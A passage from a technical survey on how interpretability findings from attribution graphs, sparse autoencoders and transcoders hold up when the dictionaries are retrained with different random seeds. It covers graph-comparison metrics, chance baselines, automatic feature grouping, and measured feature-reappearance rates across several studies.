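where n_A and n_B are the numbers of feature nodes in the two graphs and m is the number of matched pairs active at the same token in both. With 100 nodes in each graph and 60 matched pairs, J is 60/140, or 0.43. The same formula works for edges, if an edge counts as shared when both graphs connect the matched features at its ends.

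Jaccard scores ignore edge strength, so a weak edge counts as much as a strong one, and an edge just above the pruning threshold in one graph and just below it in the other counts as a complete disagreement. A weighted version helps with both problems. It adds up the smaller of the two strengths for each edge and divides by the sum of the larger ones, counting a missing edge as zero.

The strength and sign of edges need to be compared separately. A correlation between the weights of matched edges shows whether strong edges in one graph are also strong in the other, but it is unaffected by overall scale. Sign agreement is the share of matched edges that have the same sign, excitatory or inhibitory, in both graphs. If "Dallas" excites "Texas" in one graph and inhibits it in the other, a researcher would draw opposite conclusions from the two graphs.

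Li combines these checks in a graph reconstruction score. Let A be the matrix of edge weights from one seed and Â the prediction of it from the other seed's graph. The score is

1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A‖²

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a graph with no edges scores 0. A prediction with every edge at half its correct strength scores 0.75, while one with the right strengths and all the signs reversed scores −3. Because the errors are squared, the strongest edges dominate, and a graph can score well with many of its weaker edges wrong. Li also adds up the errors over all tokens before dividing, so tokens with strong edges count for more.

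The score depends on which edges are in A. Li computes it once with the weights between all features and once with only the weights between features active at each token. Only the second set is close to what an attribution graph contains, though its weights are still per unit of activation.

Paths are harder to compare. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled edges along it, so a researcher can list the strongest paths in each graph, translate the features, and compute a Jaccard score for the two lists. This test is strict because every feature on a path must have a match. If 70% of features have one and the matches are independent, only 34% of paths through three features can match, even before comparing edges. If seed B splits a feature into two, one strong path also becomes two weaker ones, and both may be too weak to make the list.

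A more lenient measure is the share of A's total path strength that lies on paths also present in B. An even more lenient one compares the total strength of all routes between two groups of features, for example from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features. This total doesn't show whether the routes go through Texas, so each step has to be compared separately.

### Unmatched features and error nodes

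Leaving out unmatched features can inflate all these scores. Suppose 40 of 100 features in A have matches, and the edges among those 40 agree perfectly with B's. Edge agreement is then 100%, but it excludes the other 60 features and their edges. Unmatched features need to stay in the denominator, preferably weighted by influence, since ten unmatched features near the output may matter more than fifty weak ones on the first token.

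Error nodes cause the opposite problem because they match too easily. Both graphs have an error node for the same layer and token, so a program that compares node names will count the two as shared, even though the errors they contain may be quite different. Token and logit nodes also raise the score because they are the same in every graph for the prompt. If two graphs have 50 features each with no matches, but share the same 10 tokens, 1 logit and 20 error positions, their Jaccard score is 31/131, or about 0.24. A fair node score would count only features, with the influence from error nodes reported separately.

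Two scores from the circuit-tracing literature, replacement and completeness, can show how much of a graph is covered when supernodes are compared across seeds. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) applies them to graphs whose features have been sorted into supernodes. Replacement is the share of the influence from prompt tokens to output that flows through grouped features. Completeness is the share of incoming edges, weighted by influence, that start from grouped features. The paper's automatic grouping of the Dallas graph on Gemma-2 2B scores 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness, while a human grouping published for the same prompt scores 0.30 and 0.70. Even if two seeds agreed perfectly on supernodes like the human ones, the comparison would leave out 70% of the influence from prompt tokens to output.

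### Baselines

Some agreement arises by chance. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others has a cosine of about 0.18, far above the average of zero. If 80% of edges are positive in both graphs, two unrelated graphs will agree on the sign of 68% of them. Scores should therefore be compared with a baseline that preserves properties such as the number of features and the share of positive edges, and removes only the correspondence between the seeds.

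Li's experiment shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The fitted sparse maps scored 0.57 on the graph of all features. Maps that used the same number of randomly chosen vectors, with refitted weights, never scored above 0.003. Keeping the fitted weights but shuffling which feature of B each weight belonged to gave about −0.5. Randomly rotating B's whole dictionary and refitting the maps gave 0.13. This third baseline is the most demanding, because the maps are still fitted by greedy search and the angles within B's dictionary are unchanged. Since it scored 0.13, a score of 0.1 for the original maps would not have been evidence of a match.

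Shuffling positions gives a useful baseline for comparing active features, because it shows how much of the overlap comes from features that fire almost everywhere. Li found that when a feature with a close match in the other seed was active at a token, the match was active there 84% of the time. When Li took the other seed's activity from a random position instead, the figure was 8%.

A badly designed baseline can make a method look better or worse than it is. Birardi and Paulo tested their supernodes by suppressing the features for one state and amplifying those for another, then checking whether the model named the second state's capital. Their baseline was to amplify the 200 most influential features. In an early version, it succeeded for 82% of states, as often as their own method. This was because the baseline features had inherited the supernode labels, which let the procedure pick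 the best subset of concepts for each swap. Without the labels, the baseline's success rate fell to 2%.

### Grouping features automatically

Grouping features into supernodes automatically removes the risk that a person will choose the groups to make two graphs match. Three methods automate the grouping, and each uses different information.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group features by their role in the computation. Each feature gets an attribution profile with two parts: how much each prompt token contributed to its activation, and how much it contributes to each of the likeliest outputs. For two features, the method computes one cosine for the input parts and one for the output parts, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean. With cosines a and c, this is

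2ac / (a + c)

so features must be similar in both respects. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. After averaging over prompts, the method applies spectral clustering, which turns the similarities into coordinates and then groups nearby points. The researcher chooses the number of groups, for instance 64 for a set of prompts about state capitals.

The harmonic mean keeps features with opposite effects apart. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with 14.4% when a standard clustering method used the profiles directly. Arora and colleagues applied ADAG to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, so they had no dictionary to retrain with a different seed. Their profiles would still suit a seed comparison well, because prompt tokens and outputs are the same under every seed. A researcher could compare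 a group from A with a group from B without matching any features.

Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting groups features by how they respond to related prompts, called probes. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes four or five probes, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. A feature that consistently peaks on one content word, such as "Texas", is a detector for that word, and one that fires on related words represents a concept. A feature with diffuse activity represents a relationship. A feature in a later layer that peaks on words like "is" just before a particular answer is a "say" feature for that answer. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. In the Dallas graph, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including Texas, Dallas and "say Austin". The names make supernodes easy to compare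 between seeds, but two supernodes named Texas could still have different edges.

Cao and colleagues also use their Wasserstein distance to group features. They compute it for all pairs of features in a circuit, using the concatenated hidden states of every layer, and repeatedly merge the closest features until a chosen number of groups remains. To test the groups on Gemma-2 2B, they had a language model describe half of a group's members and then pick out the other half from an equal mix of members and outsiders. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 52% for groups based on decoder cosine similarity. Guessing would give about 50%, so the Wasserstein groups are only loosely coherent.

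To compare groupings from two seeds, a researcher can restrict both to matched features and compute the adjusted Rand index

(R − E) / (1 − E)

R is the share of feature pairs that both groupings put in one group or both separate. E is the value of R expected for random groupings with the same group sizes. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The index uses only matched features, which again leaves out part of each graph, so it should be reported with the share of influence it covers.

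A low index doesn't necessarily mean that the seed changed anything, because rerunning a grouping method on the same graph, or using a different method, can also change the groups. ADAG's final step, k-means, usually starts from random centers, and its groups for the capitals prompts were not well separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, so features near a border could easily change groups. Probe prompting has no random start, and when Birardi and Paulo moved each threshold by 10%, at most 1.5% of features changed role. They kept the probes fixed, though, so this doesn't show how new probes would affect the roles. When they compared their four roles with four clusters that k-means found in the same measurements, the adjusted Rand index was between 0.24 and 0.60, depending on the subject of the prompts.

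The remedy is to first measure how much the method varies on its own, by grouping seed A's graph several times with new random starts or new probes and recording how well the results agree. Only a further drop in agreement between A and B can be due to the dictionaries. For example, an index of 0.6 between seeds would suggest such a drop if repeated groupings of one graph scored 0.95, but not if they scored 0.62. A measure from Cao and colleagues could help find the stable part. For two features, it divides the number of circuits in which they share a supernode by the number in which at least one of them appears. Computing it over repeated groupings of one graph, instead of over many circuits, would show which features belong together regardless of the random start.

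Even a real difference between groups of features may not affect the conclusion. In Birardi and Paulo's swaps toward Texas, the human grouping used an average of 4 features at a time and changed the answer to Austin for 38 of 49 states. The automatic grouping used an average of about 97 and changed the answer for 40.

### Scoring the two-basis example

The two-basis example from the previous section, in which seed B's features are seed A's turned by 45 degrees, shows how far these measures can diverge. The decoder cosines are:

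| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| d₂ | 0.707 | −0.707 |

Pairing d₁ with b₁ and d₂ with b₂ gives a total of 0, while the other pairing gives 1.414, so the Hungarian algorithm pairs d₁ with b₂ and d₂ with b₁. Both matches just pass the 0.7 threshold, and if the encoders turned along with the decoders, they pass the stricter rule too. But d₂ inhibits the target (edge weight −0.5), while its match b₁ excites the target (edge weight 0.354).

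A nonnegative sparse map does slightly better. It reproduces d₁ exactly, but its best approximation to d₂ leaves a remainder of 0.707, well above Li's tolerance of 0.436. A map that allows negative weights reproduces both exactly.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Features matched one-to-one, threshold 0.7 | 2 of 2 |
| Features matched one-to-one, threshold 0.9 | 0 of 2 |
| Edge overlap (Jaccard), threshold 0.7 | 1.00 |
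| Sign agreement of matched edges | 1 of 2 |
| Graph reconstruction, one-to-one matching | 0.50 |
| Graph reconstruction, nonnegative sparse map | 0.55 |
| Graph reconstruction, signed sparse map | 1.00 |
| Total effect of the pair on the target | 2.5 under both seeds |

The reconstruction scores in the table use edge weights per unit of activation. Multiplying each weight by seed A's activations, as in an attribution graph, raises the score for the nonnegative map from 0.55 to 0.94. The edge from d₂ still has the wrong sign, but the edge from d₁ is six times as strong and dominates the score.

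The pair's total effect is exactly the same under both seeds, but its influence in the pruned graphs may differ, because pruning uses absolute values. The pair's absolute values add up to 3.5 under seed A and 2.5 under seed B. If those of the target's other inputs add up to 2.5 under both seeds, the pair has 58% of the direct influence on the target under seed A and 50% under seed B.

The total is also useful only if the grouping method puts d₁ and d₂ together, and ADAG probably wouldn't. If the target is the only output considered, the contributions of d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs, so ADAG gives the pair a similarity of zero. It would group b₁ and b₂, whose contributions have the same sign, if their input profiles were similar. Seed A would then have two supernodes, one of them inhibitory, where seed B has one.

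## Experiments that retrain sparse autoencoders

The seed experiments with the most runs train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at a single layer. They count how many features in one SAE have a counterpart in another, but do not build attribution graphs.

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Two seeds shared 42% of their features under the strict rule, which requires a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP in the larger Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. An earlier EleutherAI blog post on the same work reported 53% for an SAE of the smaller size on the same Pythia MLP, so these figures are uncertain by about ten points.

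The cosine similarities between matched features formed two clusters, one high and one low, so most features had either a close counterpart or none. This is probably why nearest-neighbor matching found counterparts for almost the same share of features as one-to-one matching.

The share of features that appeared in only one SAE fell slowly as SAEs with new seeds were added. It was still about 35% with nine SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the trend better than one that falls to zero.

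Many unmatched features make sense to a human reader. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description identified text that activates it. Features found under more seeds scored higher on average. But a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865 out of 1, even though its cosine similarity to its assigned partner in the other seed was only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can get high scores, although hardly any of their features recur. A readable label on a node is therefore weak evidence that the node would reappear after retraining.

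### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Two seeds are too few to measure how often a feature recurs, so Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. They trained every SAE on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. The feature's reappearance rate is this count divided by 95.

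The mean rate was about 0.75, so a feature picked at random has roughly a 75% chance of a match in one new dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95, meaning it recurred in nearly every run, and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05, meaning it recurred in almost none. The paper gives two slightly different counts for this setup. In one, 52% of features are stable and 10% are unstable, which leaves 38% in between. In the other, 45% are stable and 8% are unstable, which leaves 47%.

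Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tend to respond to spelling, such as the letters "wr" at the start of a word, while stable features more often respond to phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those for stable features. The word "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively.

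To test how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of either stable or unstable features from the SAE's output. The unstable sets had four times as many features, to make up for the difference in activity. They then measured explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces, and the change in GPT-2's next-token loss when the SAE's output replaced the original activation. Removing unstable features barely changed explained variance and raised the loss modestly. Removing a quarter as many stable features worsened both far more.

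So the features that don't reappear with a new seed seem to matter little on average text. But an attribution graph explains a single prompt, and a feature that fires on one token in 550 can have almost no effect on average loss even if it determines the answer whenever it fires. Such features seem most likely to matter on prompts that depend on spelling, such as acronyms.

### Different features in the same subspace

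Unstable features from different seeds don't match one by one, but their decoder directions share some structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found the few directions that best account for all the unstable decoder directions from one seed. These accounted for another seed's unstable features nearly as well. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their decoder directions in one seed also worked almost as well on another.

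This fits the two-basis example, in which two seeds divide up one plane differently, but the shared subspace here is much larger than a plane. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, is 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. For stable features it is about 620. Two seeds can divide up a 450-dimensional subspace in many different ways, so a researcher couldn't expect a supernode that merges all the unstable features to mean anything.

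A synthetic experiment shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly under every seed. The other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the subspaces that the SAEs learned for them overlapped across seeds more than chance would predict. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

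In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with close neighbors in their own dictionary were more likely to recur across seeds. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to give each seed more freedom to place its features. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each of three values of k. Crowding alone distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Firing frequency scored only 0.61.

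A feature with many close neighbors might pass the threshold by matching a neighbor of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing activations. Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. This result is also encouraging for attribution graphs, because a match is of little use there unless both features are active on the same prompt.

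### A dictionary pooled from many seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues also used their runs to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled features from several SAEs, skipping any whose decoder cosine similarity with a feature already in the pool was 0.7 or more. They then estimated how often each pooled feature recurred, kept the 16,384 most frequent, and briefly trained the resulting SAE on about 2 million tokens.

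This SAE reached nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, the pooled dictionary did slightly better than an ordinary one at detecting concepts with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656) and on automatic interpretation (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests of targeted interventions (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

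The brief training moved some features back toward lower reappearance rates, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction. Even so, pooling looks like a promising way to make graphs depend less on one seed, if it works for transcoders. The main drawback is the compute needed for the extra runs. Pools from as few as four SAEs consisted mostly of features with high estimated reappearance rates, but four runs of the smaller cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would take about 840 GPU-hours by Ameisen and colleagues' estimate.

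### Stability and the sparsity rule

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies they cite had reported over 90% overlap for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the difference and measured the associated loss in reconstruction quality. Some of their results for layer 7 of GPT-2 are below, all for SAEs with 16,384 features. JumpReLU is a variant that learns a separate cutoff for each feature.

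| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about 60 active features, the ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features, but its reconstruction is much worse than TopK's. The worse reconstruction may explain part of the difference in stability, since TopK SAEs also become more stable as k and explained variance fall. It can't explain all of it, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active features is clearly more stable than the TopK SAE with 32, even though they reconstruct about equally well. JumpReLU looks like the best compromise here, since it equals the best TopK reconstruction with a third as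 many unstable features.

The order can reverse on synthetic data. In the toy test by Song and colleagues, a standard SAE's average cosine similarity with the true directions was 0.63, compared with 0.97 for TopK. But each input had at most three active features, and they set k to three. Nobody knows the right k for a real model, or whether one value works for every token.

### The role of dictionary size

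Peng and colleagues retrained TopK SAEs of three sizes on text embeddings from a Gemini model. They matched features one-to-one, requiring a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Features in the dictionary | k | Matched in the other seed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matched features falls as the dictionary grows, but their number rises. The largest dictionary has over 17,000 more reproducible features than the smallest, along with nearly 15,000 more that the second seed doesn't reproduce. Size may not be the only cause of the falling share. The largest SAE also had twice the k, and all three trained for the same number of steps, so the largest may have been less fully trained. Paulo and Belrose found that a larger k lowers overlap and longer training raises it. They also found lower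 overlap in larger dictionaries when they held k and training time fixed.

The effect of autoencoder size varies, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. At layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, the unstable share never exceeded 2.4%, though the stable share fell from 56% to 48%.

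More training doesn't remove the instability. In the main GPT-2 setup, the unstable share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstruction error is also a poor guide to whether the features have settled. They varied the amount of data instead of the seed, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference in reconstruction but shared only 2% of its features. One trained on 50 million tokens nearly matched the reference in reconstruction but still shared only 29%. Two transcoders with equal reconstruction error could likewise have mostly different features.

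At the other extreme, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3% of features matched with a cosine above 0.7, which they contrast with the 30% from Llama. But they also report that the decoder directions within each of their SAEs generally had cosines near 1 with each other. If that is true of this SAE, almost any feature from one seed would pass the threshold with almost any feature from another, so the 93.3% would be weak evidence of stability.

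### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The headline figures differ in almost everything except the threshold of 0.7.

| Source | Where the SAE was trained | Features | What counts as a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 42% |
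| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | Decoder, one-to-one | 54.5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Decoder, nearest neighbor, in both other seeds | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder, nearest neighbor, in one other seed | 75% |

This table doesn't show that GPT-2's features are more stable than Llama's, because the GPT-2 dictionary is an eighth of the size and its features can count as matched even if their encoders differ. The results also depend on how many seeds must contain a match. If Gerasimov and colleagues had required a match in nearly every seed, as they do for stable features, their 75% would have been about 50%.

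A single pair of SAEs can be compared in several ways. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures: the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbor, the share of features for which this similarity is above 0.7, and the share that meet this threshold and also pass the strict encoder-and-decoder rule.

Song and colleagues report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. This figure is the mean cosine after one-to-one matching, not the share of features that match. With a mean of 0.80, all the features would pass a threshold of 0.7 if every pair had a cosine of 0.8, but only half would pass if half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.6.

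Inactive features can also distort the figures. When Lim and colleagues raised k from 64 to 256, the share of stable features dropped from 64% to 3.4%, but only 21% of the features in the k = 256 dictionary still fired often enough to count as live. About 16% of those live features were stable, which is still very low but nearly five times the share for the whole dictionary.

Comparisons within one study are safer because the model, data and matching rule stay the same, but they may still overestimate how many features different seeds share. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data order fixed, and Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes seeds easier to match. If the seed also changes the data order, as it can in transcoder training, the runs might have fewer features in common.

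### From feature counts to graphs

The nodes of an attribution graph should match more often than the dictionary as a whole, because a graph contains only active features and stable features fire more often. The averages from Gerasimov and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If 52% of 16,384 features are stable and each fires on 0.44% of tokens on average, then of the 64 features active at a typical token, about 38 are stable, 3 are unstable, and 23 are in between. A second seed would therefore probably reproduce most, but far from all, of the nodes at this layer.

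That estimate is for an SAE, which only reconstructs activations. A transcoder has to learn an MLP's computation, and the seed could affect this differently. The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained are the most similar to transcoders, since they reconstruct MLP outputs, which a transcoder must also produce. But their encoders take those outputs as input, while a transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input, so they can't be used to determine which inputs a transcoder's features would respond to.

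None of these counts measures edges, and a matched feature can easily lose one. Suppose a Dallas feature in seed A has decoder direction d, and its match in seed B has direction 0.7d + 0.714u, where u is perpendicular to d. Their cosine is 0.7, just enough to count as a match. If the encoder of a downstream Texas feature has a dot product of 0.5 with d and −0.5 with u, then, ignoring rescaling, the edge weight is 0.5 under seed A and 0.35 − 0.357 = −0.007 under seed B. Both graphs have a Dallas node, but only seed A's has a noticeable edge from Dallas to Texas.

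## Experiments that retrain transcoders

Retrained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give only indirect evidence of what a new seed does to a transcoder. Two teams have retrained transcoders. Neither compared attribution graphs across seeds, but one found that whether a feature copies one of the MLP's own neurons helps predict whether it will reappear after retraining.

### Two seeds at one layer

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders with k = 64 on layer 22 of the 34 layers in Google's open model Gemma 3 4B. For each of five dictionary sizes, they trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted shared features by the strict rule from the SAE experiments, which requires a cosine above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, but they did not require one-to-one matches. The table gives their counts, along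 with percentages of the dictionary and of the shared features calculated from those counts.

| Features in the dictionary | Shared features | Share of the dictionary | Share of activations | Neuron features among the shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65k | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128k | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256k | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% | 12,600 (62%) |
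| 1M | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% | 10,500 (48%) |

A dictionary with 32 times as many features has only about twice as many shared ones. The fraction of activations that come from shared features matters more for graphs, because graphs contain only active features. Of the 64 features active at a typical token, about 19 have a counterpart in the other run for the smallest dictionary and about 9 for the largest. A similar estimate for SAEs on GPT-2 was 38 stable features out of 64, although it didn't take the encoders into account. Two graphs could share fewer nodes than these counts suggest, since a feature's counterpart may not be active on the same token.

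### Features that copy a neuron

The last column of the table counts neuron features, transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both align closely with one neuron of the MLP. The decoder comparison is simple, because each neuron writes along a single direction. The encoder comparison takes an extra step. A neuron in Gemma's MLP computes

a = σ(g) · u

where g and u are the dot products of the input with two weight vectors, W_gate and W_up. The function σ is close to zero when g is negative and close to g when g is large. A strongly active neuron therefore computes roughly g times u, and its gradient with respect to the input is

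u · W_gate + g · W_up

If g and u are about equally large, this points along the sum of the two weight vectors when u is positive and along their difference when u is negative. Each neuron therefore behaves like two features, one for each sign of u. The 10,240 neurons at layer 22 provide 20,480 directions that a transcoder can copy, and these directions stay the same when the seed changes.

Neuron features recur far more often than other features. At the smallest dictionary size, 94% of neuron features have a match in the other run, compared with 9% of other features. At the largest size, the figures are 91% and 1%.

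The definition doesn't guarantee this result. If two features each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same neuron but are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is only 0.49, well below the threshold. To match, each would need a cosine of about 0.84 with the neuron. So either most neuron features are much closer to their neurons than the definition requires, or features from the two seeds deviate from the neuron in the same way.

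The same pattern appears in SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs with 262,144 features on the output of the same MLP, using similar settings and a slightly looser definition of a neuron feature. They found that 83.4% of the neuron features recurred, compared with 1.2% of the others. Overall, 4.8% of the SAE features had a match, compared with 8% for transcoders of that size. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) had already found in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that transcoder features were easier to interpret than SAE features. Any advantage transcoders have in reproducibility looks small.

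### A different result with JumpReLU

The paper's abstract claims that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, but its results with JumpReLU complicate that claim. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the JumpReLU transcoders with different code, and also used that code to train TopK transcoders for comparison. The results below are for 262,144 features. A live feature is one that fired at least once across about 200,000 tokens.

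| Transcoder | Live features | Neuron features | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, main code | 259,000 | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| TopK, second code | 83,000 | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| JumpReLU, second code | 202,000 | 13,000 | 67,000 |

The JumpReLU transcoders share three times as many features as the main TopK ones, and at least 54,000 of these shared features are not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave the question of what they are to future work. For each of the two transcoders trained with the second code, 33% to 34% of live features are shared, compared with 8% for the main TopK transcoder. The training recipe may therefore matter more here than the sparsity rule.

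This result matters for attribution graphs because many of the public transcoders used to build them are JumpReLU transcoders, including Google's Gemma Scope 2 set for Gemma 3. Neuron features account for about 47% of activations in the JumpReLU runs, and the reported overlap between the two sets implies that nearly all of them are shared. Shared features therefore probably account for at least about 40% of the activations at this layer, roughly twice the figure for the main TopK transcoders. The share could be much higher, depending on how often the other 54,000 features fire.

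### Features that stay near their random start

Overlap is low in the main TopK runs partly because many features hardly change during training. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the starting weights of two transcoders with 262,144 features to their weights after 15,000 steps. For neuron features, the median cosine similarity between the trained encoder direction and its random starting direction was close to zero. For other features, the median was 0.48, and the values were spread almost evenly over the whole range.

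In a space with 2,560 dimensions, the random starts from two seeds are almost perpendicular. Let c be the cosine between a trained encoder direction and its start. Even if two features learned exactly the same thing, the cosine between them would be only about

1 − c²

because the parts left over from the random starts have nothing in common. At the median of 0.48 this is 0.77, so the pair could still match. Once c exceeds 0.55, the result falls below 0.7 and a match becomes practically impossible. Since the values are spread almost evenly, this rules out matches for nearly half of the non-neuron features, whatever they learned. Some of them may respond to the same text under both seeds. A comparison of activations could find such pairs, but the weight-based rule would miss them.

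The JumpReLU code normally starts the encoders with a length of about 0.1 instead of 0.577, which leaves less of the random start to get rid of. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a JumpReLU transcoder from the larger starting weights, most of its live features still turned well away from their starting directions, including those that were not neuron features.

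Another experiment started each encoder at a randomly chosen neuron direction with 10% noise, and each decoder at zero. Under ordinary training with 256k features, 11% of features ended with an encoder cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 92% under the new initialization. The share for decoders rose from 12% to 93%.

The change made little difference to quality. In a comparison with k = 32, the share of variance left unexplained rose slightly, from 0.195 to 0.209. The KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's predictions shift when the transcoder replaces the MLP, improved from 1.29 to 1.16. So two quite different dictionaries can imitate the same MLP about equally well, as the theory of dictionary learning predicts. The starting weights partly determine which one training produces.

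Initializing features at neuron directions would probably also make seeds agree more. But with 262,144 features and 20,480 directions, each run would start about 13 features at every direction, so some of the agreement would arise simply because features in both runs stayed near the same starting points. A researcher would need other evidence to show that a feature reflects the MLP's computation.

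### Matching the slope of the MLP

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's slope with the MLP's. Each slope is a Jacobian matrix, and Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, each flattened into a vector.

For the Gemma Scope transcoder at layer 22, the alignment was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Other late layers and larger Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern, except in the last few layers. An alignment of 0.3 is low, but a sparse approximation cannot reproduce the whole Jacobian. An equal number of the MLP's own most active neurons scored only 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

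The effect of a path in an attribution graph depends on the slopes of the transcoders it passes through. If only neuron features reproduce the MLP's slope, paths through them should be more reliable than paths through other features. These paths should also agree better across seeds, because the original and retrained transcoders approximate the same neurons. The claim about seeds is an inference, since Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each transcoder with the MLP, not with its retrained copy.

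The test also measures only the effects of very small changes, so it can miss features that matter when a researcher switches them off completely. For example, a feature that adds a nearly constant vector whenever a certain phrase appears barely affects the slope, but removing it could change the model's answer.

### A whole model under five seeds

The second experiment covers every layer of a very small language model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that splits a model's weights into parts. For comparison, they trained per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) under five seeds, with about 4,000 features and an average of 16 active at a time. They matched each feature in one run to the feature in another run with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged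 these similarities.

| | Trained to match each MLP's output | Trained to match the model's final output |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.35 |

The first column describes the usual way of training. The 0.81 for per-layer transcoders is an average cosine, so it can't be compared directly with the much lower Gemma result, which is a share of matched features. The dictionary is also only slightly larger than the 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and small dictionaries agreed best in the Gemma experiment too.

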